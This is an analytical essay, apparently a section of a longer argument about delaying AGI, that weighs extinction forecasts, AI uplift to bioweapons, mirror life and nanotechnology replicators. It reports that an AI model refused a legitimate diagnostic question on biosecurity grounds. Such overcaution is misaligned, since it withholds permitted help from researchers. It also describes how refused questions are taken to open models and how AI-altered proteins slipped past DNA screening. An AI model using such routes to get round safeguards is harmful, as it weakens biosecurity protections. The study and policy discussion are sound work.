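To weigh a delay, we need the yearly hazard. If the probability over *n* years is *p*, and the hazard is the same every year, the yearly hazard is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*). For Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 over a century, this is 1 − (29/30)^(1/100), or about 0.034% a year. Dividing by 100 gives nearly the same answer because the risk is small.

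| Estimate | Outcome | AI | Engineered pandemic | Engineered pandemic, per year | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom's respondents, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 2% | 0.022% | 5% (weapons), 0.5% (accident) |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 3.3% | 0.034% | Part of a 2% category |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1% | 0.013% | No separate question |
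| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.00013% | No separate question |

The yearly figures assume a constant hazard, although the real one may well jump as a technology matures.

### Pandemics and language models

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a study that asked about a single year rather than a whole century. Researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. According to TIME, the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025.

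The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a language model could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect a model to do this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

The experts' median estimate of the yearly risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against tricks that get round refusals and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. In these experts' judgement, ordinary safeguards could therefore remove most of the extra risk without help from AGI.

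Forecasters in the earlier survey put the yearly risk at 1.5% if AI passed the virology test, which it since has. Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* and got a median of only 0.3%, even though they asked about a slightly broader event that also included outbreaks causing $1 trillion of damage. The median fell to 0.2% after respondents learned that language models had not significantly helped novices in a laboratory trial. The two surveys asked different groups, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves, but forecasters may be poor at predicting how an event would change their estimates.

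The first answers in that survey also varied widely around the median, with the middle half ranging from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold difference.

### Why the numbers are weak

A yearly risk of 0.3% adds up to about 26% over a century, which looks far more alarming than any figure in the table. But 100,000 deaths is only about one person in 80,000 worldwide.

Estimates of information threats mix outcomes of different severity even more. In a study by MIT researchers published in June 2026, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. The study defined a catastrophe as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports that the experts put the probability of catastrophe at 21% for cyberattacks and AI-enabled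 weapons and 12.8% for false information. A loss of $100 billion is about five times the cybercrime losses Americans reported to the FBI for 2025. That would be serious but far short of extinction, so the 21% figure is almost no help in estimating the risk of extinction.

The samples are small and unusual. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Of the 14 biology experts who started, eight were graduate students.

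Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. One of its employees thought the tournament's participants were probably less affected by wording, since superforecasters are used to probabilities and most of the experts had already thought carefully about the risks.

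Forecasters normally improve by finding out when they were wrong, but they will never get that feedback on extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a field with slow feedback and few good proxies for long-run outcomes. Some of the tournament's short-run questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of them and finds no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about existential risk, so the results so far give no reason to favor either the more worried or the less worried forecasters.

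Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that level by then. Hadshar and the institute also report participants' estimates on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. Under that assumption, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 rises from 0.225% to 1% among superforecasters and from 2% to 6% among experts. The same people would probably give higher estimates of AI risk today than they did in 2022.

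*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not rely on such forecasts at all. This seems right as a warning against trusting any single figure. Comparing the same people's estimates for two scenarios is somewhat safer, because many of their biases should affect both.

### A century with AI in it

The main flaw in using these forecasts to assess delay is that the forecasters were picturing a century in which AI keeps advancing. Williams notes that the tournament asked for all-things-considered estimates, so the pandemic figures average over futures in which AI helps attackers, helps defenders, or makes little difference. None of the figures estimates the risk in a world that delays AGI.

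Correcting for this could raise or lower the figures. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 1 in 30 for the century but expects AGI to end pandemics after 30 years. All of the risk then falls within those 30 years, at 0.11% a year instead of 0.034%, and a world that delayed AGI would continue to face that higher annual risk. If instead half the risk comes from terrorists using advanced AI, a delay that kept such AI from being built would roughly halve the risk.

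The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey of AI experts and superforecasters in May and June 2026. The survey asked about a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which AI by then can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, again meaning the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Half of that 10% falls before 2050, which implies a higher average yearly risk before 2050 than after.

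With rapid progress, the median estimate for catastrophe from any cause was 15%, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. With slow progress, the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. If the 2% risk from AI is 30% of the total, the total is about 7%, which again leaves about 5% for other causes. The experts seem to have expected about the same risk from other causes in both scenarios. If they had thought that very capable AI would soon remove most other threats, their estimate of non-AI risk under rapid progress should have been much lower.

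This is evidence against the claim that delay is dangerous, but it is not conclusive. Medians cannot be combined exactly, and some experts may have counted a plague made with AI's help as an AI catastrophe. The slow scenario describes AI only up to 2030, so AGI could still arrive in 2045 and protect people for the rest of the century.

### The ranking and the spread

AI comes first or joint first as a cause of extinction in every row of the table. The estimates agree less about the other risks. Ord and the 2008 respondents put engineered pandemics above nuclear war, while Williams reports that the tournament's superforecasters and its experts as a whole both put biological risk below nuclear war. The superforecasters also considered nuclear war more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, at 4% against about 2%. Nanotechnology tied for first in 2008, but its current rank is unknown without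 newer figures.

AI's top ranking is weaker evidence than it looks that AI is the largest risk. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) points out that when people rank very uncertain estimates, the top ones tend to be those with the largest upward errors. Agreement between groups adds less support here because the groups were not very independent. Ord worked at Bostrom's institute, and many of the tournament's experts moved in the same circles. The risk categories also overlap. UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity* reports that a Lancet commission in 2026 treated bioweapons made with AI as part of the AI threat, which counts some biological risk as AI risk.

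The estimates differ widely. Ord's figure for AI is 26 times the superforecasters', and his figure for engineered pandemics is about 330 times theirs, although part of the difference comes from his broader definition. His three largest categories other than AI add up to about 0.09% a year, while the superforecasters' total without AI is about 0.008% a year.

These gaps matter less to the choice about delay than they might seem to, because participants who gave high figures for one risk tended to give high figures for the others. Assume that a successful AGI would remove all the non-AI risk, which favors speed, and that each AI figure is the risk of launching AGI. Waiting a year then makes humanity safer if safety work in that year removes more than about 0.9% of the AI risk on Ord's figures, 1.3% on the tournament experts', or 2% on the superforecasters'. McAleese guesses that a 50% risk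 would fall by one percentage point a year, a relative cut of 2%. That would be well above the threshold on Ord's figures and about equal to the threshold on the superforecasters'.

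## Biological threats: experiments, accidents and attacks

Laboratory accidents and state weapons programmes existed long before modern AI, and a pause in AI development would leave them as they are. The danger from people using AI models, by contrast, depends on which models they can get. The harm from a delay therefore depends partly on how much of the biological danger comes from each source.

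### The record so far

In 1977 a strain of H1N1 influenza appeared in China and the Soviet Union and then spread around the world, twenty years after its subtype had died out in people. Flu viruses mutate constantly as they spread, yet this one was almost identical to strains from 1950, so it had probably been kept in a freezer since then. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* gives a laboratory accident or an escape from a live-vaccine trial as the most likely origin. Many samples were also sensitive to temperature, which *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* describes as a marker of research on weakened live vaccines.

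At a World Health Organization meeting in April 1976, experts had urged extreme caution with live vaccines made from another H1N1 strain, because the vaccine virus might spread. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* explains that they were responding to reports that several investigators planned to make such vaccines. Most infections in 1977 were mild, and estimates of the number of deaths vary widely. That mildness is not reassuring, because many older people still had some immunity from the 1950s, and nobody would have any against a truly new virus. A similar accident nearly happened in 2005, when laboratories in 18 countries received routine testing kits containing H2N2, a flu strain that had not circulated since 1968. Health agencies told them to destroy the samples.

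In 1979 a plume of anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet production plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) describes it as one of the largest known human anthrax outbreaks. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, and for years its officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, so the outbreak ended by itself, but the same mistake with a contagious agent could have started an epidemic.

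A programme like that had trained staff and industrial equipment and did not need help from a chatbot. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) suggests that states may gain less from AI than other actors, relative to what they can already achieve. It adds that even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms when a programme already has specialists and advanced equipment.

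Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had tried biological weapons first. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* reports that the cult opened a weapons laboratory in 1990 and released botulinum toxin at several sites, including near Japan's parliament. The toxin was harmless, and nobody noticed the attacks. In 1993 the cult released anthrax over a neighbourhood, where some pets and birds died but no people were hurt.

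*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) examines how the cult developed its weapons, drawing on interviews with key members, some of them on death row. The cult had motive, time and a laboratory, but its biological weapons failed. Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas someone with suitable training can make a chemical weapon by following the recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

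One cult in the 1990s is weak evidence, but it fits a wider pattern. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that successful biological attacks are extremely rare, and that people who want to commit them seldom have the expertise. If attacks are rare because of this lack of expertise, an AI that supplied it would remove an important protection. As of October 2026, there was no public evidence that an AI agent had started a biological weapons project by itself, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. The more immediate concern is that a person could use a capable AI assistant to carry out an attack.

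### Beginners in the laboratory

Early trials found that language models gave people little "uplift", the researchers' term for the ability a tool adds. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI test with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 improved accuracy only slightly, if at all, compared with using the internet alone. In an exercise by the think tank RAND, attack plans written with a language model were not significantly more viable than plans written without one.

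Results for planning changed as the models improved. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a trial in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave a 2.53-fold uplift and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 gave a 1.70-fold uplift. It also lists a laboratory trial by Anthropic that found no evidence of uplift but had only eight participants.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger laboratory trial. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had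 the internet without AI. Both groups received only safety training. Their tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus standing in for a dangerous one.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The AI users did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), although this difference could be due to chance. A larger share of them also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4 (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

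So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The setting was easier than a real attacker's in some ways, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, but harder in others, because participants had only eight weeks and used models that are now more than a year old.

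The result may mean that laboratory skill is a barrier no text can remove. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and failing repeatedly. Even moving a small amount of liquid correctly can take a student more than 50 attempts.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives a different explanation, based on the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. For one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and join them. The original analysis counted 56 AI users as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of these (21%) succeeded, which suggested that poor hand skills had stopped most of the others. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their final attempt with pieces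 and a method that could have worked, which puts the success rate at 41% (12 of 29).

The models often gave bad advice. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The 41% may still exaggerate what beginners can do, because the people who chose correctly may also have been the most able. Even so, bad advice is a much less durable barrier than a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. A repeat of the trial today could well find more uplift.

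### Tests on a screen

AI does much better on tests that involve no hands-on laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about troubleshooting difficult experiments. Virologists answering within their own specialities got 22.1% right, and the best model in the original study got 43.8%. According to Hindustan Times, the latest models were scoring between 55% and 61% by May 2026.

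Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether beginners could use this ability. They gave 57 people problems from eight sets of digital biology tasks, some with AI and some without, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. With AI, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

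On the virology test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts scored 22%. Only ten people took the written tests, and the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which weakens the comparison. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On one long virology task, people with AI did no better than people without it, probably because the organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper. Some of the uplift on other tasks may therefore have come from finding the right information rather than from deeper help.

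Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past its safeguards.

Laboratory robots may narrow the gap between digital and physical work. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a robot, which then assembled DNA correctly in three trials. Someone using such a robot would need less manual skill, but would still need access to the robot, the materials and a way to notice when an experiment had gone wrong.

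The trials also concentrate on beginners, who may not be the most worrying group. Chan and colleagues think people with university-level training in biology may gain more from AI, because they can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers. If so, a trial could find no effect on beginners even though AI makes this smaller, partly trained group considerably more dangerous.

### DNA orders and AI-written genomes

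A person who wants to turn a design into an organism usually has to buy DNA, and suppliers compare orders with known dangerous sequences. Wittmann and colleagues investigated whether AI could defeat this check. According to Chan and colleagues, Wittmann's team used protein-design software to generate altered versions of proteins of concern, and existing screening systems did not reliably detect them. The researchers disclosed the weakness responsibly, and revised systems detected many more of the altered proteins.

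A design that passes the screening software may still not work as a protein, and someone would have to make it to find out. The experiment therefore revealed a weakness in the screening, but it did not show that an attacker could get a working toxin through it. The repair is encouraging, although Wittmann and colleagues expect further progress in protein design to require stronger screening soon. Other researchers have found that gaps in the ordering system let customers get round the checks without AI.

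AI can also write whole genomes. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used a model called Evo to design genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Evo learns from DNA sequences much as a language model learns from text. The researchers based their designs on a small, well-studied phage and produced 16 viruses that worked in laboratory tests. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes this as the first time generative AI had helped to write a complete, functional genome.

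These viruses killed bacteria and posed no threat to people. Black and colleagues later found that the model succeeds only with genomes fairly close to known ones. According to Chan and colleagues, no published study has taken a new human pathogen from AI design to laboratory validation. A dangerous pathogen would need several traits at once, such as the ability to spread efficiently and evade immunity, and a novel sequence guarantees none of them.

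The developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect people out of its training data. Another team partly restored the missing ability by training the model further, so withholding data offers only limited protection. Evo 2 is also far from AGI. One survey found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. A treaty that restricted only general-purpose AI would not cover any of these tools.

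### How developers rate their own models

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a stricter safety designation, AI Safety Level 3. Zhang and colleagues report that this decision was based partly on trials in which the model gave notable help with acquiring bioweapons.

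OpenAI defines two levels of biological capability for its models. A model reaches High if it could meaningfully help people with basic training create known threats, and Critical if it could help experts create highly dangerous new ones or carry out the whole process of creating a threat without human help. OpenAI first applied the High level in July 2025, to its ChatGPT agent, as a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) covers tests for both levels.

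A precautionary rating reflects a company's uncertainty, so it is weak evidence about how much a model would help a real attacker. A reassuring result can be equally weak evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), also from November, describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Beam or the Chinese model Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift, but says the results were not statistically significant and the trial included no laboratory work. Comparing two models is also a poor way to measure uplift, because both might help a great deal.

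### Mirror life

Mirror life does not exist, but it may come closer to threatening everyone than any ordinary plague. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. Life on Earth uses right-handed DNA and builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids, and a mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout.

Researchers have made individual mirror molecules for decades. These are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Unlike a mirror bacterium, they cannot reproduce. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* in December 2024 with a 299-page technical report, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria. Several of them had been working towards that goal. Kate Adamala, the lead author, had been one of four principal investigators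 on a major US grant for mirror-cell research, according to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*.

Mirror bacteria might evade the immune system because immunity depends heavily on molecular shape. Immune receptors recognise many invaders by fitting molecules on the invaders' surfaces, and enzymes break down molecules that fit them. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that these receptors and enzymes often cannot recognise or act on mirror-image molecules. Many antibiotics also depend on shape, as do the viruses that prey on bacteria in nature. A mirror bacterium might therefore kill its host simply by growing unchecked.

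A mirror bacterium would also have a handicap, because it could use fewer of the nutrients around it, but the scientists concluded that a sufficiently robust one might still survive and spread. *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, by McCarty and Moorhouse, cites the technical report's warning that such organisms could fatally infect people and drive vulnerable plants and animals to extinction. Mirror life might be an existential threat, unlike most pandemics, because the survivors might be left without crops or a functioning natural world.

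All of this is inferred from known biology, since nobody has observed a mirror organism. British science advisers noted that a mirror structure might help a bacterium evade immunity but might also interfere with some of the ways bacteria infect cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. Mirror bacteria could be less dangerous than the warning suggests, but it would be reckless to build one to find out.

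Adamala and colleagues judged in 2024 that the ability to create mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years. Researchers have made mirror versions of some of the cell's machinery, but nothing that reproduces. AI might shorten that timeline, although current models have little data on mirror molecules to learn from.

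This timetable is one of the better examples for Goertzel's side of the argument. If a ban delayed AGI for 30 years, mirror life could become possible during the ban, and people would have to deal with it without an AGI's help. But people can also refuse to make it. The scientists said that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe, but that research on useful mirror molecules should continue. Mint reported in May 2026 that the moratorium had held so far.

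That restraint is a counterexample to Goertzel's claim that people will not voluntarily halt technological progress, since these scientists gave up one of their own goals without a police state forcing them to. Mint attributes the success to unusually favourable conditions. The field was small, its researchers agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, and its pioneers were willing to stop. There was also no commercial money in the dangerous part of the work, and no government had staked its competitive position on completing it first.

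Mirror life is also much easier to give up while it is still a decade away. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that pretty much everyone agrees on this, but adds that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might think. The agreement has not yet been tested in a situation where a laboratory could create mirror life within a year.

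### What a delay does to the biological hazard

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that accidents, state programmes and unaided attackers create a 0.1% yearly risk of biological catastrophe. Suppose that models already in circulation add another 0.1%, and that more capable models short of AGI would add 0.3% more. The cost of ten years without AGI then depends heavily on what the delay covers:

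| What the delay covers | Yearly biological risk | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI only, while weaker models keep improving | 0.5% | About 5% |
| All more capable models, starting now | 0.2% | About 2% |
| All models that help attackers, starting before their release | 0.1% | About 1% |

The last column shows the most that an AGI available from the start could have prevented, and a real AGI might prevent much less. The table also leaves out what happens after the delay, when developers would resume building models that help attackers. The additional 0.3% would then come back unless people had used the delay to improve their defences.

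It is too late to introduce early controls on some models because their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, are already public. Chan and colleagues point out that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer monitor the model's use or withdraw it. Other people can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and a new law would not delete the copies already downloaded.

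Closed models with stricter safeguards do not solve this problem if open ones are just as useful. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes an informal test in which Claude Opus 5.5 refused, on biosecurity grounds, to answer a legitimate question about a diagnostic method. Four leading open-weight models answered it, and a molecular biologist gave the best two answers 85%. One of those two cost five cents. The test used a single question and a single judge, so it is weak evidence of which model is best at biology, but it illustrates how easily someone can take a refused question to another model.

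The risk from existing models may rise during a pause. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study often did worse than the models could do alone, so people could become more dangerous just by learning to use those models better. Better laboratory robots would also help them, and a pause on AI models would not necessarily stop anyone from building those robots.

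## Nanotechnological threats: engineering calculations about machines not yet built

Molecular manufacturing has no equivalent of the accident records and laboratory trials that give some idea of the biological danger. The evidence consists instead of calculations about what its machines could do and a long dispute over whether anyone could build them.

### From proteins to factories

The engineer K. Eric Drexler, in *Engines of Creation* (1986), started from the molecular machines inside living cells. A ribosome, for example, reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the right order to make a protein. Drexler took this as proof that programmable machines of molecular size can work, and he proposed to get from there to general manufacturing in stages:

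1. Biochemists learn to design proteins that fold into chosen shapes, and bacteria make them from synthetic genes.
2. Engineers use these proteins as tools. A protein grips a large molecule and holds a small one against it in the right place, so that the two bond.
3. The protein tools build machines out of tougher materials, such as ceramic or diamond, that keep working where proteins would dry out, freeze or cook.
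4. Some of these machines are assemblers. Following programmed instructions, an assembler adds a few atoms at a time to a workpiece, in almost any stable pattern.

Assemblers could also build more assemblers. Drexler imagined one that copies itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes his calculation that ten hours allow 36 doublings, which turn one machine into more than 68 billion. The book also describes a factory that Drexler designed on paper in 1992. Small molecules in solution would pass through ten stages of progressively larger machines, which would join small parts into bigger ones. A product of about one kilogram would come out after about an hour.

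Most of what companies now sell as nanotechnology is much more ordinary. Some sunscreens, for example, contain very fine particles of titanium dioxide, which manufacturers produce in bulk by conventional chemistry. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017) distinguish four levels of nanotechnology, from nanomaterials and biotechnology at Level 1 to fast, atomically precise manufacturing at Level 4, where they expect the more substantial risks. The worry about today's products is that loose nanoparticles may harm health or the environment. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, in The New Atlantis, describes this as the one policy issue on which a broad consensus seemed to be forming.

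Campaigners have sometimes treated assemblers and the nanotechnology in products such as sunscreen as one subject. According to Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, the watchdog group ETC demanded a moratorium on all nanotechnology research, which would have stopped work on both.

### The gray goo calculation

Drexler warned in 1986 that tough, omnivorous replicators might spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, worked out how fast this could happen. (Ecophagy means eating the ecosystem.)

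Freitas estimated that the simplest replicator would need about 70 million atoms and weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. All living things together weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, of which 23% is carbon, enough for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of diamond-like machines. If the replicators' total mass grows exponentially from *M*₀ to *M*, the time required is *τ* ln(*M*/*M*₀), where *τ* is the time a machine takes to build its own mass. The logarithm here is about 76, and Freitas thought 100 seconds a reasonable minimum for *τ*. In theory, the replicators could therefore consume the biosphere in about 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours.

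Replicators would also have to reach the material they consume. Drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second, those from a single release would need almost a month to cover the globe. Starting from a million evenly spaced sites would cut this to about 40 minutes, but a laboratory accident would not release them that widely. They would also run short of some ingredients. The machine designs of the time contained far more sulphur than living things do, and waiting for enough of it could make replication up to 41 times slower.

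Waste heat is the tightest limit on how fast replicators could consume the biosphere. Drexler estimated that building a kilogram of such machinery would release about 100 megajoules. The Earth sheds heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it warms. In Freitas's simplified model, the planet can shed extra heat at a rate of about 2.8 × 10⁷ *T*⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts, where *T* is the surface temperature in kelvins and the second term is incoming sunlight. A warming of 4°C allows roughly 10¹⁶ watts of waste heat, about 500 times humanity's present energy use. Freitas estimates that replicators kept within this limit to avoid detection would need about 20 months to finish.

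Twenty months is probably too long. Freitas applied the 100 megajoules to every kilogram of living matter, although by his own figures less than a quarter of it would become machines, and the last doubling would build only half of those. Correcting for this cuts the last doubling to a little over two months, which is still far longer than two hours. Fast replicators would be detectable early, because the planet would heat up noticeably when they had converted only about 0.001% of the biomass.

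The heat limit assumes that the machines are inefficient. Drexler thought that very refined processes might release a thousand times less heat, so the final doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the world's water. Freitas replied that nobody had a design that efficient, and that a machine able to digest every kind of living thing would probably be among the less efficient.

Freitas's least reassuring case is "gray dust", airborne replicators that take carbon from the air and power from sunlight. The smallest durable version could block out the sun in two days. If instruments first detected the dust at 1% of its final density, only about three and a half hours would remain. More sensitive dust monitors might extend this to about 14 hours. Freitas says that every scenario he examined appears to permit early detection, but a few hours is hardly enough time to organise a response.

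Freitas's defence against gray dust is a fleet of tiny robots, launched from a million sites with 88 kg at each, that would carry a net through the whole atmosphere in about a day. The defenders would need nanotechnology as advanced as the attackers', and they would have to build and position the robots beforehand. The calculation therefore supports Goertzel on one point, that somebody has to prepare the defence and an AGI might help. It also supports a kind of restraint that Goertzel doubted would work. Freitas recommended an immediate international moratorium on building free-living artificial replicators, though computer simulations could continue. He also recommended satellite monitoring for unexplained heat and a long-term programme of defensive research.

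### Weapons are the likelier danger

By 2004 Drexler thought the fear of gray goo had become a distraction. That year he wrote "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" with Chris Phoenix, then research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) summarised the paper's message that molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient with systems that do not replicate themselves. A factory could sit on a bench and run on purified chemicals and mains electricity. It could make parts for another factory, but it could not move around, feed itself or evolve.

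A free-living replicator would need those extra abilities, and hardly any customer would want them. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that someone could build one, though with great difficulty, and they wanted governments to prohibit anything resembling one. They worried more about weapons, which would be easier to make and more likely to attract funding.

Freitas cites Drexler's estimate that a manufacturing system could produce its own mass in about 1,000 seconds. At that rate, one kilogram of machinery would grow to about 1,000 tonnes after 20 doublings, in under six hours. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, this would take about as much energy as a large power station generates in a day. Supplying the chemicals and removing the heat would slow the growth considerably, but a country that had such factories a few months before its rivals might still build an overwhelming arsenal, and the rivals,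 knowing this, might attack first.

This makes nanotechnology mainly a problem of war and arms control. Respondents to the 2008 Oxford survey seem to have agreed, since they rated weapons much more likely to cause extinction than an accident. A war with such weapons could kill enormous numbers of people, though it is less clear why it would kill everyone.

Inspectors would have trouble policing an agreement. Peterson and colleagues point out that satellites can detect much of what a nuclear weapons programme needs, but a few people in a small laboratory might develop nanotechnology weapons with general-purpose equipment. Preventing this would take monitoring on the scale of a surveillance state. To limit abuse of this monitoring, they suggest an automatic system that reveals nothing to any person until someone crosses a line that everyone has agreed on in advance. They admit it would be difficult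 to build.

### Could anyone build an assembler?

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, 2001) that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world". To control a reaction completely, he wrote, a machine would have to hold every atom nearby, and a space a nanometre across has no room for that many manipulators. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His second objection, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom would cling to the manipulator and could not be released in the right place.

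Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter, which is on the website of the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded. He wrote that his assemblers had no such fingers and did not need them. Enzymes and ribosomes already assemble molecules reliably by holding them in the right position and letting them react. This is a good answer to the claim that controlled assembly is impossible in principle. Freitas and Merkle add that both objections concern building with individual molecules, not self-replication.

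The two men argued again later that year in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he said that enzymes need water, and that a machine working in water could not make most of the materials Drexler had in mind. In a letter printed in 2004, reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler said he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis requires water. Smalley's claim looks too strong, since some enzymes work in organic solvents with very little water. But even if Smalley was wrong about water, Drexler still needed a set of reactions that would build diamond-like parts reliably, millions of times in a row. Ribosomes don't provide one, because they make only proteins.

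In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that anyone would develop mechanical self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and concentrated on the safety of nanoparticles. The US National Research Council reviewed molecular manufacturing in 2006 and accepted that theorists could calculate how such systems might perform. But it said nobody could reliably predict the speeds, error rates and efficiencies engineers would eventually achieve, and it recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

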